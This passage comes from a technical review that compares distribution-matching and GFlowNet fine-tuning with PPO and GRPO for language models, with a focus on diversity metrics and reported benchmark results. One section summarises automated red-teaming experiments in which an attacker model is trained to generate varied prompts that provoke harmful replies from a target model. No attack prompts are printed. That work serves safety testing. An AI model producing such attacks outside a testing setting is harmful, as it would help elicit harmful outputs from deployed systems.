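Length now multiplies the effect of the reward. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, one with 10 tokens and a reward of 1, the other with 20 tokens and a reward of 0.9. At β = 1, the ordinary tilted target gives them probabilities of 52 and 48 percent. Averaging per token changes these to 82 and 18 percent.

*Proof Flow* builds length into the reward. For an unfinished proof without errors, it scores each step by the log-probability that a separate model assigns to it, divided by the step's length. A 40-token step with a log-probability of −20 scores −0.5, the same as a 4-token step with −2. This removes the bias towards short steps, but gives an unfinished one-step proof with that score 61 percent (e^−0.5) of the weight of a complete proof.

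Some developers cap answer length. Kruszewski and colleagues stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens. This limits the problem, but a correct solution that needs more tokens then counts as wrong and is excluded from the target distribution.

### How PPO and GRPO fail

PPO and GRPO don't need Z or the ratio p*/π, so they avoid the first two problems. GRPO usually subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. With a verifier and N answers, the largest coefficient is then √(N − 1), or 3.9 for 16 answers, however rare the correct answer is. Both methods also clip the change in each token's probability.

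Reward-maximizing methods characteristically fail through entropy collapse, which is hard to see in the logs because the reward can keep rising. When Kruszewski and colleagues sampled 16 proofs of one test theorem from a GRPO-trained model, all 16 were identical, though this single example doesn't show how common the collapse is. Once a group contains only copies of one answer, every score equals the average and the update is zero, so GRPO without a penalty can't reverse the collapse on that problem. Distribution matching from fresh samples also gets stuck when all the samples are identical, but as long as some variety remains, its coefficients pull the model back towards the target proportions. A KL penalty or a well-tuned entropy bonus can slow the collapse.

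Stale samples, which come from an older version of the model, are a problem for both families. Correcting for them requires the ratio of new to old probability, which varies widely over a whole answer. Suppose the log-ratio of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the log of the whole ratio has a standard deviation of 1.6, and the effective sample size is about 8 percent of the batch. For 4,000 tokens it is about 0.005 percent. PPO avoids this by using one ratio per token, but then it doesn't correct for the difference in how likely the two models are to write the preceding tokens. Distributional policy gradient with a stale proposal needs the ratio for the whole answer, so stale samples are a bigger problem for it than for PPO when answers are long.

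Losses based on the gap δ need neither ratio, which helps when generation lags behind training. In the 50-step experiment, these losses trained steadily, while GRPO failed and PPO was inconsistent. But those runs used a tempered loss at β = 0.001, which is close to reward maximization, so they don't show that sampling in proportion to reward is itself more stable.

Distribution matching with fresh samples did not need gentler settings. Kruszewski and colleagues ran GRPO and α-DPG with the same learning rate and the same number of answers per problem, and obtained usable models at 13 values of α from 0 to 0.999. They tested only one task and one starting model, and they acknowledge that the method is largely untested elsewhere.

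### Quantities to log

Average reward and total loss are not enough to tell these failures apart. Recording the following quantities adds little overhead, and most of them need only probabilities and rewards that training already computes.

| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Largest p*/π in each batch, and gradient norm before clipping | Sudden jumps | A mass-covering loss has met an answer that the model had almost stopped producing |
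| Share of answers at the cap | Stays high while the success rate rises | Z is too low, or the cap is too tight |
| Share of prompts with no correct answer in the group | Stays high on the same prompts | These prompts contribute nothing and need more samples or outside solutions |
| Share of prompts at the floor on Z | More than a few percent | The reference samples are too few for the hard prompts |
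| Average and spread of δ, recorded separately | The average drifts while the spread stays steady | The learned log Z is lagging |
| Effective sample size | Falls towards 1 | β is too small, or the samples are too old |
| Age of each replayed sample and its current log-probability | Old failures have large negative gaps | Replay is pushing discarded answers back up |
| Answer length, and δ against length | Length shifts steadily, or long answers have the largest gaps | Differences per token are adding up |
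| Entropy and number of distinct answers among the correct ones | Both fall while reward rises | The model is collapsing onto a few solutions |

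## Diversity results on tasks with checkable answers

Tasks with checkable answers give the clearest test of whether distribution matching preserves diversity, because a verifier can separate varied correct answers from varied mistakes. Since 2025, four teams have run such tests on mathematics, code and optimization puzzles. Each team tested a method it had developed and reported an advantage over PPO or GRPO. The strength of this evidence depends on how the teams measured diversity and how much effort they put into the baseline.

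### What each measure captures

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability ρ, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − ρ)^k, and researchers average this over problems. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, often called precision. Pass@256 measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve within 256 attempts. Coverage matters when a verifier can pick the correct answer out of many attempts.

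Suppose one model proves each of two theorems half the time, while another always proves theorem 1 and never proves theorem 2. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. With 16 attempts per theorem, the first model's pass@16 is above 99.9 percent, while the second's is still 50 percent.

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random group of k includes at least one of them:

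pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

With 2 correct answers among 256, the estimate for k = 16 is 12 percent. When k equals n, the estimate for each problem is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so it is noisy for problems that the model rarely solves.

Pass@k counts solved problems, not distinct solutions. On the prime-number prompt, a model that always answers 11 and a model that mixes all three primes both have a perfect pass@k for every k. Pass@k can also rise because accuracy rises. If a model's success rate on a problem goes from 1 to 2 percent, its pass@64 goes from 47 to 73 percent, regardless of whether its solutions become more varied.

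Entropy measures variety, and its exponential is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. But it normally includes wrong answers, so it can fall merely because a model becomes more accurate. Entropy per token also counts rewordings of a single method as variety. A related measure, the Gini–Simpson index, is the chance that two random draws differ.

Counting distinct correct solutions comes closest to what people usually mean by diversity, but it needs a rule for when two solutions are the same. Exact text comparison counts almost every long solution as distinct, while using another language model to group solutions by method introduces that model's errors. The count also tends to grow with the number of correct answers, since a model that solves a problem in 12 of 16 attempts has more chances to show different methods than one that solves it in 4.

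All of these measures tend to change with accuracy. Comparing two models is therefore informative only if their pass@1 is similar or the researchers trained several versions of each method and compared the resulting curves.

### Lean proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues came closest to this standard in their test of α-DPG, the version of distributional policy gradient that uses α-divergences. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write Lean proofs, and took 10,000 solvable problems from the public Lean Workbook collection. They held out 200 problems for testing and trained on the rest for 200 steps. They then sampled 256 proofs of each test theorem from each model at temperature 1.

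The baselines included GRPO without a KL penalty, GRPO with a strong one (β = 0.1), and two methods designed to preserve diversity: pass@k training, which optimizes pass@k directly, and the rank-bonus method, which gives extra credit to less likely proofs. ReMax and GPG are other reward-maximizing algorithms. The table lists some of the 21 models in order of pass@1. The last column is the entropy of the premises (lemmas or earlier theorems) that a model used in its proofs of a theorem.

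| Model | Pass@1, % | Pass@256, % | Premise entropy, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 | 4.27 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.1 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| GRPO with rank bonus | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| ReMax | 69.6 | 84.5 | 2.92 |
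| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.7 | 86.0 | 3.16 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.4 | 81.5 | 2.85 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 | 2.54 |

GRPO raised precision by almost 15 points, but the resulting model proved 11 fewer theorems than the starting model in 256 attempts. The starting model had already caught up by 16 attempts. The α-DPG models with low α had the widest coverage, while those with α near 1 were about as precise as the GRPO model and lost about as much coverage.

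A formula that Kruszewski and colleagues prove helps explain this pattern. Let ρ be the model's success rate, and let π⁺ be its distribution over correct answers only. For a filtered target and any α between 0 and 1, the α-divergence splits into two parts:

D_α(π, p*) = (1 − ρ^α)/(α(1 − α)) + ρ^α · D_α(π⁺, p*).

One part of the divergence penalizes wrong answers, and the other penalizes wrong proportions among the correct ones. Suppose that on the four-answer prompt, where the verifier accepts B and C, a model answers correctly 90 percent of the time and 95 percent of its correct answers are B, compared with a target of 67 percent. At α = 0.25, the wrong answers contribute 0.14 to the divergence and the skewed proportions contribute 0.33. At α = 0.99, the wrong answers contribute 10.0 and the skew contributes 0.22. Training with α near 1 therefore optimizes almost entirely for accuracy.

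The results are less clear about whether α-DPG beats an ordinary KL penalty. GRPO with β = 0.1 also avoided the loss of coverage, and its premise entropy was slightly higher than that of the α = 0.25 model. It ended 1.3 points below that model in pass@1 and 1.5 points below it in pass@256, a difference of three theorems out of 200. Even if the α = 0.25 model proved everything the penalized model did and three more, two equally good models that differed on three theorems would show such a one-sided split a quarter of the time. The α = 0.25 model's lead of four theorems over the starting model is also too small to be conclusive.

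The two methods have nearly the same target. At β = 0.1, a correct proof has e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight of a wrong one that is equally likely under the reference model. Even for a theorem that the reference model proves in 1 percent of attempts, 99.6 percent of the tilted target's probability lies on correct proofs. A model that reached either target would have a pass@1 near 100 percent, but these two stopped near 61 and 62 percent. The difference between the models therefore reflects how far and in which direction 200 steps of training moved each one, not where training would have ended.

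Kruszewski and colleagues trained α-DPG at 13 values of α but GRPO at only one value of the penalty coefficient β, a strong one. Intermediate values of β might also give GRPO a range of compromises between precision and coverage, so the experiment doesn't show that α-DPG's compromises are better than those of GRPO with a well-tuned penalty.

At equal accuracy, the evidence mildly favours α-DPG. Four of its models, with α from 0.96 to 0.99, had a pass@1 of about 70 percent. Their pass@256 averaged 83.4 percent, against 82.3 percent for GRPO, ReMax and RLOO at similar precision, and their premise entropy was 2.9 against 2.7. But the model with α at 0.97 proved nine fewer theorems than the one at 0.96, and the model at 0.98 proved four more than the one at 0.97. These irregular changes probably come from chance differences between runs, and they are larger than α-DPG's average advantage.

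To see which theorems a model lost, the team called a theorem easy if at least 80 percent of the model's attempts succeeded, medium if 20 to 80 percent did, and hard if fewer than 20 percent did. Training with GRPO or with α-DPG at α = 0.999 made many medium and hard theorems easy, but the models could no longer prove some others from those groups in 256 attempts. The α = 0.25 model and GRPO with the strong penalty improved on fewer theorems but lost only three. If three is the count for each model, then the α = 0.25 model gained seven theorems that the starting model had failed to prove, and the penalized model gained four.

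"Unsolvable" here means only that 256 attempts failed. If a model proves a theorem once in 256 attempts on average, a batch of 256 contains no proof 37 percent of the time. So a second batch from the starting model would probably miss a few theorems that the first batch proved, and prove others. Chance could explain a loss of three theorems, but is unlikely to explain GRPO's net loss of 11.

The entropy results need similar caution because they cover all 256 attempts, including failed ones. In nats, 4.14 corresponds to about 63 equally common premises and GRPO's 2.60 to about 13. Some of that fall would occur even if GRPO kept every correct proof in its original proportion, since failed attempts tend to vary more. The team also found that the starting model already assigned high probability to 16 proofs of one theorem from each model. This suggests that training reweighted proofs the model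 could already write, but the evidence comes from a single theorem.

### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied the trajectory balance loss to long chains of reasoning. In the notation used here, their loss for an answer of n tokens is

L(y) = w · (log Z + (1/n) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − 15 · r̂(y))².

The term r̂ is the reward, normalized over a group of eight answers as in GRPO. The multiplier 15 corresponds to a temperature of 1/15, or 0.067. A small three-layer network predicts log Z from the model's internal representation of the prompt. The weight w is the ratio of the whole answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it, with the ratio clipped to a narrow interval around 1. Zhu and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by n because gradients exploded on answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

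They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The table gives the average success rate over 16 samples per problem, an estimate of pass@1. REINFORCE++ is another reward-maximizing algorithm.

| Method | 7B, average of six, % | 32B, average of six, % |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5 | 27.1 |
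| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 |

The team highlights gains of 10.0 points over GRPO and 5.1 over PPO, which come from the larger model. With the 7B model, the gains were 3.2 and 3.7 points. On the 2023 AMC, a school mathematics competition, the 7B FlowRL model trailed all three baselines by 9 to 12 points. For programming, the team started from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation of Qwen. FlowRL scored 37.4 percent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 35.1 for PPO and 32.8 for GRPO.

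Some of the baselines look weak. After GRPO training, the 32B model's accuracy on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, fell from 27 to 19 percent, and REINFORCE++ made the same model worse on MATH-500. All the baselines followed the standard recipes of veRL, a public training library, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps as FlowRL. Zhu and colleagues compared reward multipliers of 5, 10, 15 and 30 for FlowRL, which gave averages of 31.3, 34.4, 35.6 and 35.1 on the 7B model. With a multiplier of 5, FlowRL did worse than PPO and GRPO.

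The published loss is also much closer to reward maximization than its derivation suggests. If four of the eight answers are correct, 15 · r̂ is +15 for those four and −15 for the others. The matching term, (1/n) · log(π/π_ref), is far smaller. It is only 0.1 even if training makes a 1,000-token answer e^100 times as likely as under the reference model. The learned log Z also contributes little, because r̂ averages zero within every group. Without these two small terms, the gradient points in the direction w · r̂(y) · (1/n) · ∇log π(y), which is GRPO's update before clipping. The reference model determines the update only when all eight answers have the same score.

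If the training code follows the published formula, FlowRL's gains probably come mostly from something other than sampling in proportion to reward, such as how it limits its updates. Removing the stabilizing weight w lowered the 7B average from 35.6 to 26.7 percent, below every trained baseline. That drop is almost three times as large as the gain from switching from GRPO to FlowRL.

Li and colleagues object that FlowRL still minimizes a reverse KL and so remains prone to mode collapse. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the KL is reversed, explaining that they can sample only from their own model and not from the target. The objection is correct about the loss, but a reverse KL at a moderate temperature would still pull the model towards the reference proportions. FlowRL's reward term is so much larger than its matching term that it removes most of that pull, whichever direction the divergence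 has.

Zhu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the diversity of 16 attempts at each problem from the AIME, a harder American competition, on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that at least 14 attempts took essentially the same approach, and a 5 means that no approach appeared more than three times.

| Method | Diversity score, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1.11 |
| GRPO | 1.23 |
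| PPO | 1.31 |
| FlowRL | 2.28 |

Zhu and colleagues describe this as roughly double the diversity of every baseline. The scale starts at 1, so this ratio means little, and a score of 2 still means that 11 to 13 of the 16 attempts used the same main approach. GPT-4o-mini was also instructed to detect "even SUBTLE differences in methodology", so it may have counted small variations. The comparison has no score for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether FlowRL preserved diversity or only lost less of it than the others.

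Most of the rated attempts were also wrong. On the two AIME sets, about 13 percent of FlowRL's attempts were correct with the 7B model and 23 percent with the 32B model, so a high diversity score could reflect a variety of failed attempts. The team published one worked example, a geometry problem about boxes. The GRPO model applied the same inequality three times and got stuck, while the FlowRL model reduced the problem to a cubic equation and solved it.

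Two other results give indirect evidence about diversity. On LiveCodeBench, FlowRL's pass@16 was 56.3 percent, against 54.5 for PPO. This 1.8-point lead is smaller than its 2.3-point lead on single attempts, so drawing more samples did not favour FlowRL. On the 7B mathematics models, raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered the untrained model's average by 4.8 points, GRPO's by 0.3 and FlowRL's by 0.8. This change should strongly affect a model that spreads its probability over many tokens, so all the trained models had probably become much more concentrated.

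Li and colleagues later ran FlowRL starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a different training set. It averaged 40.2 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, below GRPO's 42.5. On optimization puzzles with images, it scored 38.9 to GRPO's 38.4. These results show that FlowRL's advantage over GRPO depends on the setup, but they don't refute the original results, because Li and colleagues were testing a competing method and had no particular reason to tune FlowRL.

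### Replay with trajectory balance

The main practical strength of the GFlowNet loss is that it works with samples from any source. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) used this in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*. In their system, TBA, some GPUs only generate answers, using slightly old copies of the model, and put them into a shared replay buffer. Another GPU trains continuously on samples from that buffer, using the VarGrad version of trajectory balance with 20 answers per prompt.

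The buffer keeps only the newest copy of each answer, so an answer that the model repeats many times takes up one place. For each training prompt, the system samples either from the latest additions or from the whole buffer, where it can favour answers with high rewards.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested TBA on three tasks. The first was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They started from RhoMath, a 1-billion-parameter model that solved 40.3 percent of the test problems. Three 82-minute TBA runs on four GPUs raised this to an average of 54.6 percent. The only baseline with similar accuracy was VinePPO, a PPO variant that estimates the value of intermediate steps by sampling. They calculate that VinePPO would need nearly 50 times as long.

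This is good evidence for speed, but the accuracy score uses a single greedy answer per problem, so it doesn't measure diversity. Replay also played a small role, since 95 percent of the draws in the main setup came from the latest additions, which were at most three updates old. Older samples hurt accuracy, and the best values of β were so low (falling from 0.012 to 0.004) that training was close to pure reward maximization. Training became unstable when β was about 0.003.

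The second task was summarizing Reddit posts, with Pythia models trained on a learned reward model's scores. At 410 million parameters, TBA matched PPO's win rate of 86 percent, measured with a larger reward model, and stayed about as close to the reference model. It ran about five times as fast as asynchronous baselines that other researchers had optimized for speed. Replay was more useful here, with about half of the draws coming from the latest additions to the buffer. When Bartoldson and colleagues lowered that share from 50 to 40 percent, the win rate fell from 82 to 67 percent. They didn't measure diversity on this task either.

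They did so only on automated red-teaming. In this task, an attacker model writes prompts meant to provoke a harmful reply from another model, and a classifier decides whether the attack worked. Diversity is the average distance between numerical representations (embeddings) of 1,024 sampled prompts. The earlier GFlowNet method in the table trained on a single GPU and alternated between generating and learning.

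| Attacker | Method | GPUs | Hours | Diversity | Successful attacks, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Earlier GFlowNet | 1 | 11.9 | 0.65 | 96.6 |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 4 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 94.5 |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 16 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 96.0 |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 64 | 2.9 | 0.49 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Earlier GFlowNet | 1 | 37.4 | 0.32 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | TBA | 8 | 5.7 | 0.35 | 98.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | TBA, larger buffer | 8 | 5.7 | 0.37 | 94.8 |

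With GPT-2, generating more attacks improved both success and diversity, but even with 64 GPUs, TBA's attacks were much less diverse than the single-GPU method's at about the same success rate. With Llama, TBA's prompts were more varied but slightly less successful, so the methods weren't compared at equal success rates. TBA's sevenfold speedup also used more hardware. Its smallest GPT-2 run took 6.8 GPU-hours instead of 11.9, and its Llama runs took 46 instead of 37. Both methods sample in proportion to reward, so the table gives little evidence about how proportional sampling compares with maximization.

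Most of the figures for competing methods come from earlier publications, so the team did not have to tune those methods but could not control for differences in software and settings. TBA was also at a disadvantage because its result is the accuracy at the end of training, while VinePPO's comes from the checkpoint that did best on held-out problems. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that selecting checkpoints would have raised TBA's accuracy by about a point.

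### Matching within a group of samples

Li and colleagues' distribution-matching policy optimization, or DMPO (a method for diffusion models has the same name), adds a term to the GRPO loss. The term is λ times the mean squared difference between two distributions over the answers sampled for one prompt. In the target distribution, each answer's share is proportional to exp(r/β). In the model's distribution, the share is proportional to exp(φ), where φ is the answer's average log-probability per token.

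The tests covered ten kinds of optimization problem, such as finding a short tour through many cities, for which finding the best solution is computationally hard but checking a proposed one is easy. The test set had 1,000 problems in text form and another version with images. The success rate is the share of solutions that are valid. The quality ratio compares each valid solution with one from a standard heuristic program and counts invalid solutions as zero.

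| Method | Text: valid, % | Text: quality, % | Images: valid, % | Images: quality, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.4 | 40.1 | 55.7 | 38.4 |
| GPG | 88.6 | 32.7 | 54.6 | 36.8 |
| GSPO, a GRPO variant | 82.6 | 41.2 | 57.7 | 39.7 |
| DMPO | 85.3 | 43.9 | 61.9 | 43.1 |

DMPO's solutions were better on average, at 44.5 percent in mathematics against GRPO's 42.5. The quality ratio averages the quality of individual answers, so a model that always gave the same excellent answer would score highest. It therefore doesn't measure mode collapse, although Li and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of it. The only direct measure of variety they discuss is entropy, and DMPO's was lower than GRPO's, which suggests less variety. They interpret this as "structured diversity", meaning confident steps within varied reasoning, but they don't count distinct solutions to support that reading. GRPO's answers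 had also shrunk to under 200 tokens while DMPO's stayed near 400, and the extra reasoning could explain much of the difference in quality.

Matching within a group cannot recover an answer that the model no longer samples. Suppose a group for the four-answer prompt contains A, A, B and B. At β = 1, the target gives each A a share of 0.13 and each B a share of 0.37. Because C isn't in the group, the loss is the same whether the model's probability for C is 15 percent or one in a million. If every sampled answer is B, the target and the model's distribution are both uniform over the group, and the added term is zero.

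Using per-token averages also changes the term's target. Suppose one valid solution has a quality of 0.9 and another 0.4. At β = 1, the shares match only if their average log-probabilities differ by 0.5 per token. If both solutions are 400 tokens long, the better one is then e^200 times as likely as the other. This contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that a perfect match would make the model sample in proportion to exp(r/β). In practice the term still favours the better answer, much as GRPO does, and evens out probabilities only between answers with similar rewards.

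This may be why the matching term did little on its own. Without the GRPO loss, it reached a quality ratio of 38.5 on the image problems, against 38.4 for GRPO alone and 43.1 for the combination. Replacing the squared difference with a Jensen–Shannon divergence gave 38.6. The improvement therefore comes from combining the two losses, as Li and colleagues also say. Their ablations vary λ, which worked best between 0.3 and 0.7, and the temperature of the matching term, which worked best between 0.8 and 1.2. They do not vary the strength of GRPO's own KL penalty, so it is unclear how much of the gain a better-chosen penalty would have produced.

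### Smaller comparisons of GFlowNets with reinforcement learning

Before FlowRL, *Flow of Reasoning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used GFlowNet training to produce varied reasoning from a small number of examples. Zhu and colleagues adopted its practice of having GPT-4o-mini grade a set of solutions for diversity. Any comparison that uses this practice has the same weakness, unless the grader sees only correct solutions and the same number from each model.

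Zhu and colleagues also tried a loss, designed by other researchers for image generators, that adds a GFlowNet term to PPO. In a comparison of accuracy only, the 7B model averaged 33.7 percent with this loss, 32.0 percent with PPO and 35.6 percent with FlowRL.

For red-teaming with GPT-2, Bartoldson and colleagues plotted TBA and the earlier GFlowNet method alongside published results for PPO with a novelty bonus, REINFORCE, RLOO and online preference optimization. TBA was one of the methods that no other method beat on both attack success and diversity. This plot is more informative about proportional sampling than the speed comparison because it shows diversity and success together. But the reinforcement learning results came from a single earlier study by the developers of the GFlowNet method, and the learned classifier that judged the attacks can be wrong.

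## Diversity results on open-ended text and learned reward models

No program can mark a short story correct or incorrect, so researchers who test diversity on open-ended text replace the verifier with a learned reward model, a classifier or another language model acting as judge. All of these make mistakes. Researchers also cannot count distinct correct answers, because a request for a metaphor has too many good answers to list. Most convert each answer into an embedding and report the average distance between answers to the same prompt.

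Such a measure doesn't separate good variety from bad, so it means little without a quality score for the same samples. On the four-answer prompt, the chance that two draws differ is 0.64 for the reward-tilted target at β = 1. A model that gives all four answers equally often scores 0.75, even though it produces the worthless answer D about 24 times as often as the target does. Off-topic text also raises embedding distances. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with a diversity bonus and penalizes excessive length and answers in the wrong language, because both can raise measured diversity without making the answers more useful.

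### Estimating the distance to the target

A developer who has written down a target can also ask how far the trained model is from it. With P(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), the two divergences are

KL(π‖p*) = E[log(π(y)/P(y))] + log Z, where y is a sample from π,

KL(p*‖π) = E[log(P(y)/π(y))] − log Z, where y is a sample from p*.

Both need log Z, and the forward KL also needs samples from the target. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) gives lower and upper bounds on log Z. The lower bound comes from drawing K answers from a proposal distribution q, averaging their importance weights P(y)/q(y), and taking the logarithm. On average, the result is at most log Z. Replacing one of the K answers with an exact sample from the target gives the upper bound, because the result is then at least log Z on average. For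 the four-answer prompt at β = 1, with the reference model as the proposal, both bounds approach the true value of 1.555 as K grows.

| Answers per estimate (K) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 1.62 |

Exact samples from the target are available in some cases. If the target keeps only texts that pass a test, rejection sampling produces exact samples. If the target consists of reviews that fit a given star rating, the developer can draw a review from the reference model and then draw a rating from the classifier's probabilities for that review. The review is an exact sample from the target for whichever rating was drawn. If a graded reward has a known maximum, the developer can accept each answer drawn from the reference model with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), which would accept 64 percent of answers in the example. A Bradley–Terry reward model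 usually has no known maximum, so this method doesn't work for it.

For long answers, a few weights dominate the average and the bounds become loose. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo builds K answers in parallel, token by token, and regularly replaces poor beginnings with copies of promising ones. A learned "twist function" scores each beginning by estimating the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of it. In the GFlowNet example, where A and B start with u while C and D start with v, the exact values are 4.47 for u and 5.79 for v, so beginnings with v are copied more often. Inaccurate twist functions loosen the bounds but don't invalidate them.

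Estimates that use only the model's own samples can miss an answer the model has almost stopped producing. Suppose a model has learned the right proportions of A, B and D but produces C once in a million draws. At β = 1, its true reverse KL is 0.27 and its true forward KL is 2.69. A batch without C gives an estimate of 1.29 for log Z, and both divergences appear to be zero. If the developer knows the correct log Z from another source, the forward estimate comes out at −0.20. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the developer can tell that something is missing. Exact target samples would contain C 23 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the forward KL to detect modes that PPO has dropped.

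A small divergence in both directions shows that training worked, but not that the reward was sound.

### Continuing sentences and filling in stories

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* contains some of the earliest experiments on text, using models that are tiny by current standards. In the first experiment, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) learned to write the next sentence after prompts taken from a collection of web pages. The target was the model's own distribution over whole sentences, sharpened with a temperature T below 1. The team drew eight sentences per prompt, recorded the log-probability of the most likely one, and measured diversity as the average distance between the sentences' embeddings.

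The baselines included ordinary and tempered token-by-token sampling, as well as beam searches such as diverse beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and pushes them apart. At low T, the trained model found likelier sentences than any baseline given the same number of samples. With five times as many beams, the beam searches found sentences that were about as likely. The trained model's sentences were still notably more diverse than those from diverse beam search, and about as diverse as those from the most diverse baselines.

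The experiment shows that a model can learn to do in one pass what otherwise takes a compute-intensive search. It does not show how proportional sampling compares with reward maximization, because none of the baselines was trained with reinforcement learning. The reward was the base model's own likelihood, which was not fitted to human judgements.

In the second experiment, GPT-2 Large filled in the fourth sentence of a five-sentence story, and each candidate was weighted by the probability of the whole story with that sentence in place. The team trained the model on 900 stories and tested it on 100 others.

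| Method | Similarity to the original sentence (BERTScore) | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.081 | 2.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.094 | 2.7 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 0.184 | 3.4 |

The gain probably comes from a target that takes the ending into account. The team reported no diversity figure here, and measuring similarity to one original sentence does not account for other good ways to complete the story.

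A third task used variety indirectly. To classify a sentence about a film as objective or subjective, the model wrote ten short rationales, produced an answer from each, and took a majority vote. With 10 labelled examples, GFlowNet fine-tuning reached 71.4 percent accuracy, against 64.3 percent for supervised fine-tuning. With 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 89.7 percent to 87.7 percent. The supervised model answered without rationales, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of varied rationales from the effect of using rationales at all.

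### Four divergences, one target

Go and colleagues trained a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 towards several targets with f-DPG, which generalizes distributional policy gradient, using the forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergences. For each target they changed only the divergence, so their results can't be due to a difference in targets, unlike those of many comparisons with PPO.

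The test closest to preference tuning took its reward from a sentiment classifier. The reward was log φ, where φ is the classifier's probability that a text is positive. With β = 0.1, the target distribution weighted each text by φ^10. A text with φ = 0.99 therefore had 2.6 times the weight of an equally likely text with φ = 0.9, and about 900 times the weight of one with φ = 0.5.

The model trained with the reverse KL, which here is the usual KL-penalized method, got the highest sentiment scores and the lowest entropy. It also came closest to the target by that measure, but did badly on the other three divergences. Training with any of the other three reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall. The order of the methods stayed the same as model size increased to 1.5 billion parameters.

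In another set of tasks, every text had to contain a particular word, which occurred naturally in between 1 in 1,000 texts ("amazing") and 8 in a million ("Wikileaks"). The forward KL ended up further from the target than all the other usable divergences, even when the team measured closeness by the forward KL. The reverse KL can't be used with a target that excludes texts without the word, so the team tested it only on a softer version of the target. The team attributes the forward KL's poor results to its noisy updates. If a word occurs in 8 of every million texts, the first sample that contains it has a ratio p*/π of 125,000. Larger batches reduced the noise, but the forward KL still did worse. The samples came from the current model, so the result applies to the on-policy form of the forward KL. A separate proposal distribution, as Khalifa and colleagues used, might have helped.

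Targets for averages gave mixed results. For biographies that should all be about science and mention women half the time, the reverse KL did best but appeared to lose diversity. Another task was to make GPT-2 write about Muslims as favourably as it wrote about Christians, according to a classifier. The average score for Muslims rose from 68 to 80 percent of the score for Christians. Total variation converged poorly on that task. The model started close to the target, where each coefficient still jumps between +0.5 and −0.5.

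Another experiment helps explain why reverse KL loses diversity. Its targets were pretrained models with the same architecture as the trained model, which could therefore represent them exactly. Under reverse KL, entropy still dropped sharply at first, but the model then recovered and covered the rest of the distribution. This supports the view that lasting collapse comes partly from the model being unable to represent its target. Forward KL still lagged with these targets, which suggests that noise held it back more than limited capacity did.

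The diversity evidence is also limited. On the required-word tasks, the reverse KL lowered the entropy per token, but the generated sentences were not significantly less varied. The team also estimated every divergence by importance sampling. If the samples came only from the trained model, the estimates could have missed answers the model had lost, as described above. For the sentiment task, the weight φ^10 never exceeds 1, so the team could have checked the estimates against exact target samples from rejection sampling.

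### GDPO and preference data

Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024), in *GDPO*, apply a GFlowNet loss to a fixed dataset of answer pairs, in which people preferred one answer of each pair. Like direct preference optimization (DPO), the method is offline and needs no separate reward model. It gives each beginning s of an answer a score R(s):

log R(s) = log π_ref(last token of s) + π_ref(stop | s)^(1/γ) + preference term.

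The first term is the reference model's log-probability for the latest token, given the tokens before it. With γ = 0.5, the second term is the square of the probability that the reference model would stop there, so it adds at most 1 and discourages the model from stopping mid-sentence. The preference term applies only at the end of an answer. It is 0 for the preferred answer and log 0, or minus infinity, for the rejected one, so the code presumably uses a finite penalty instead.

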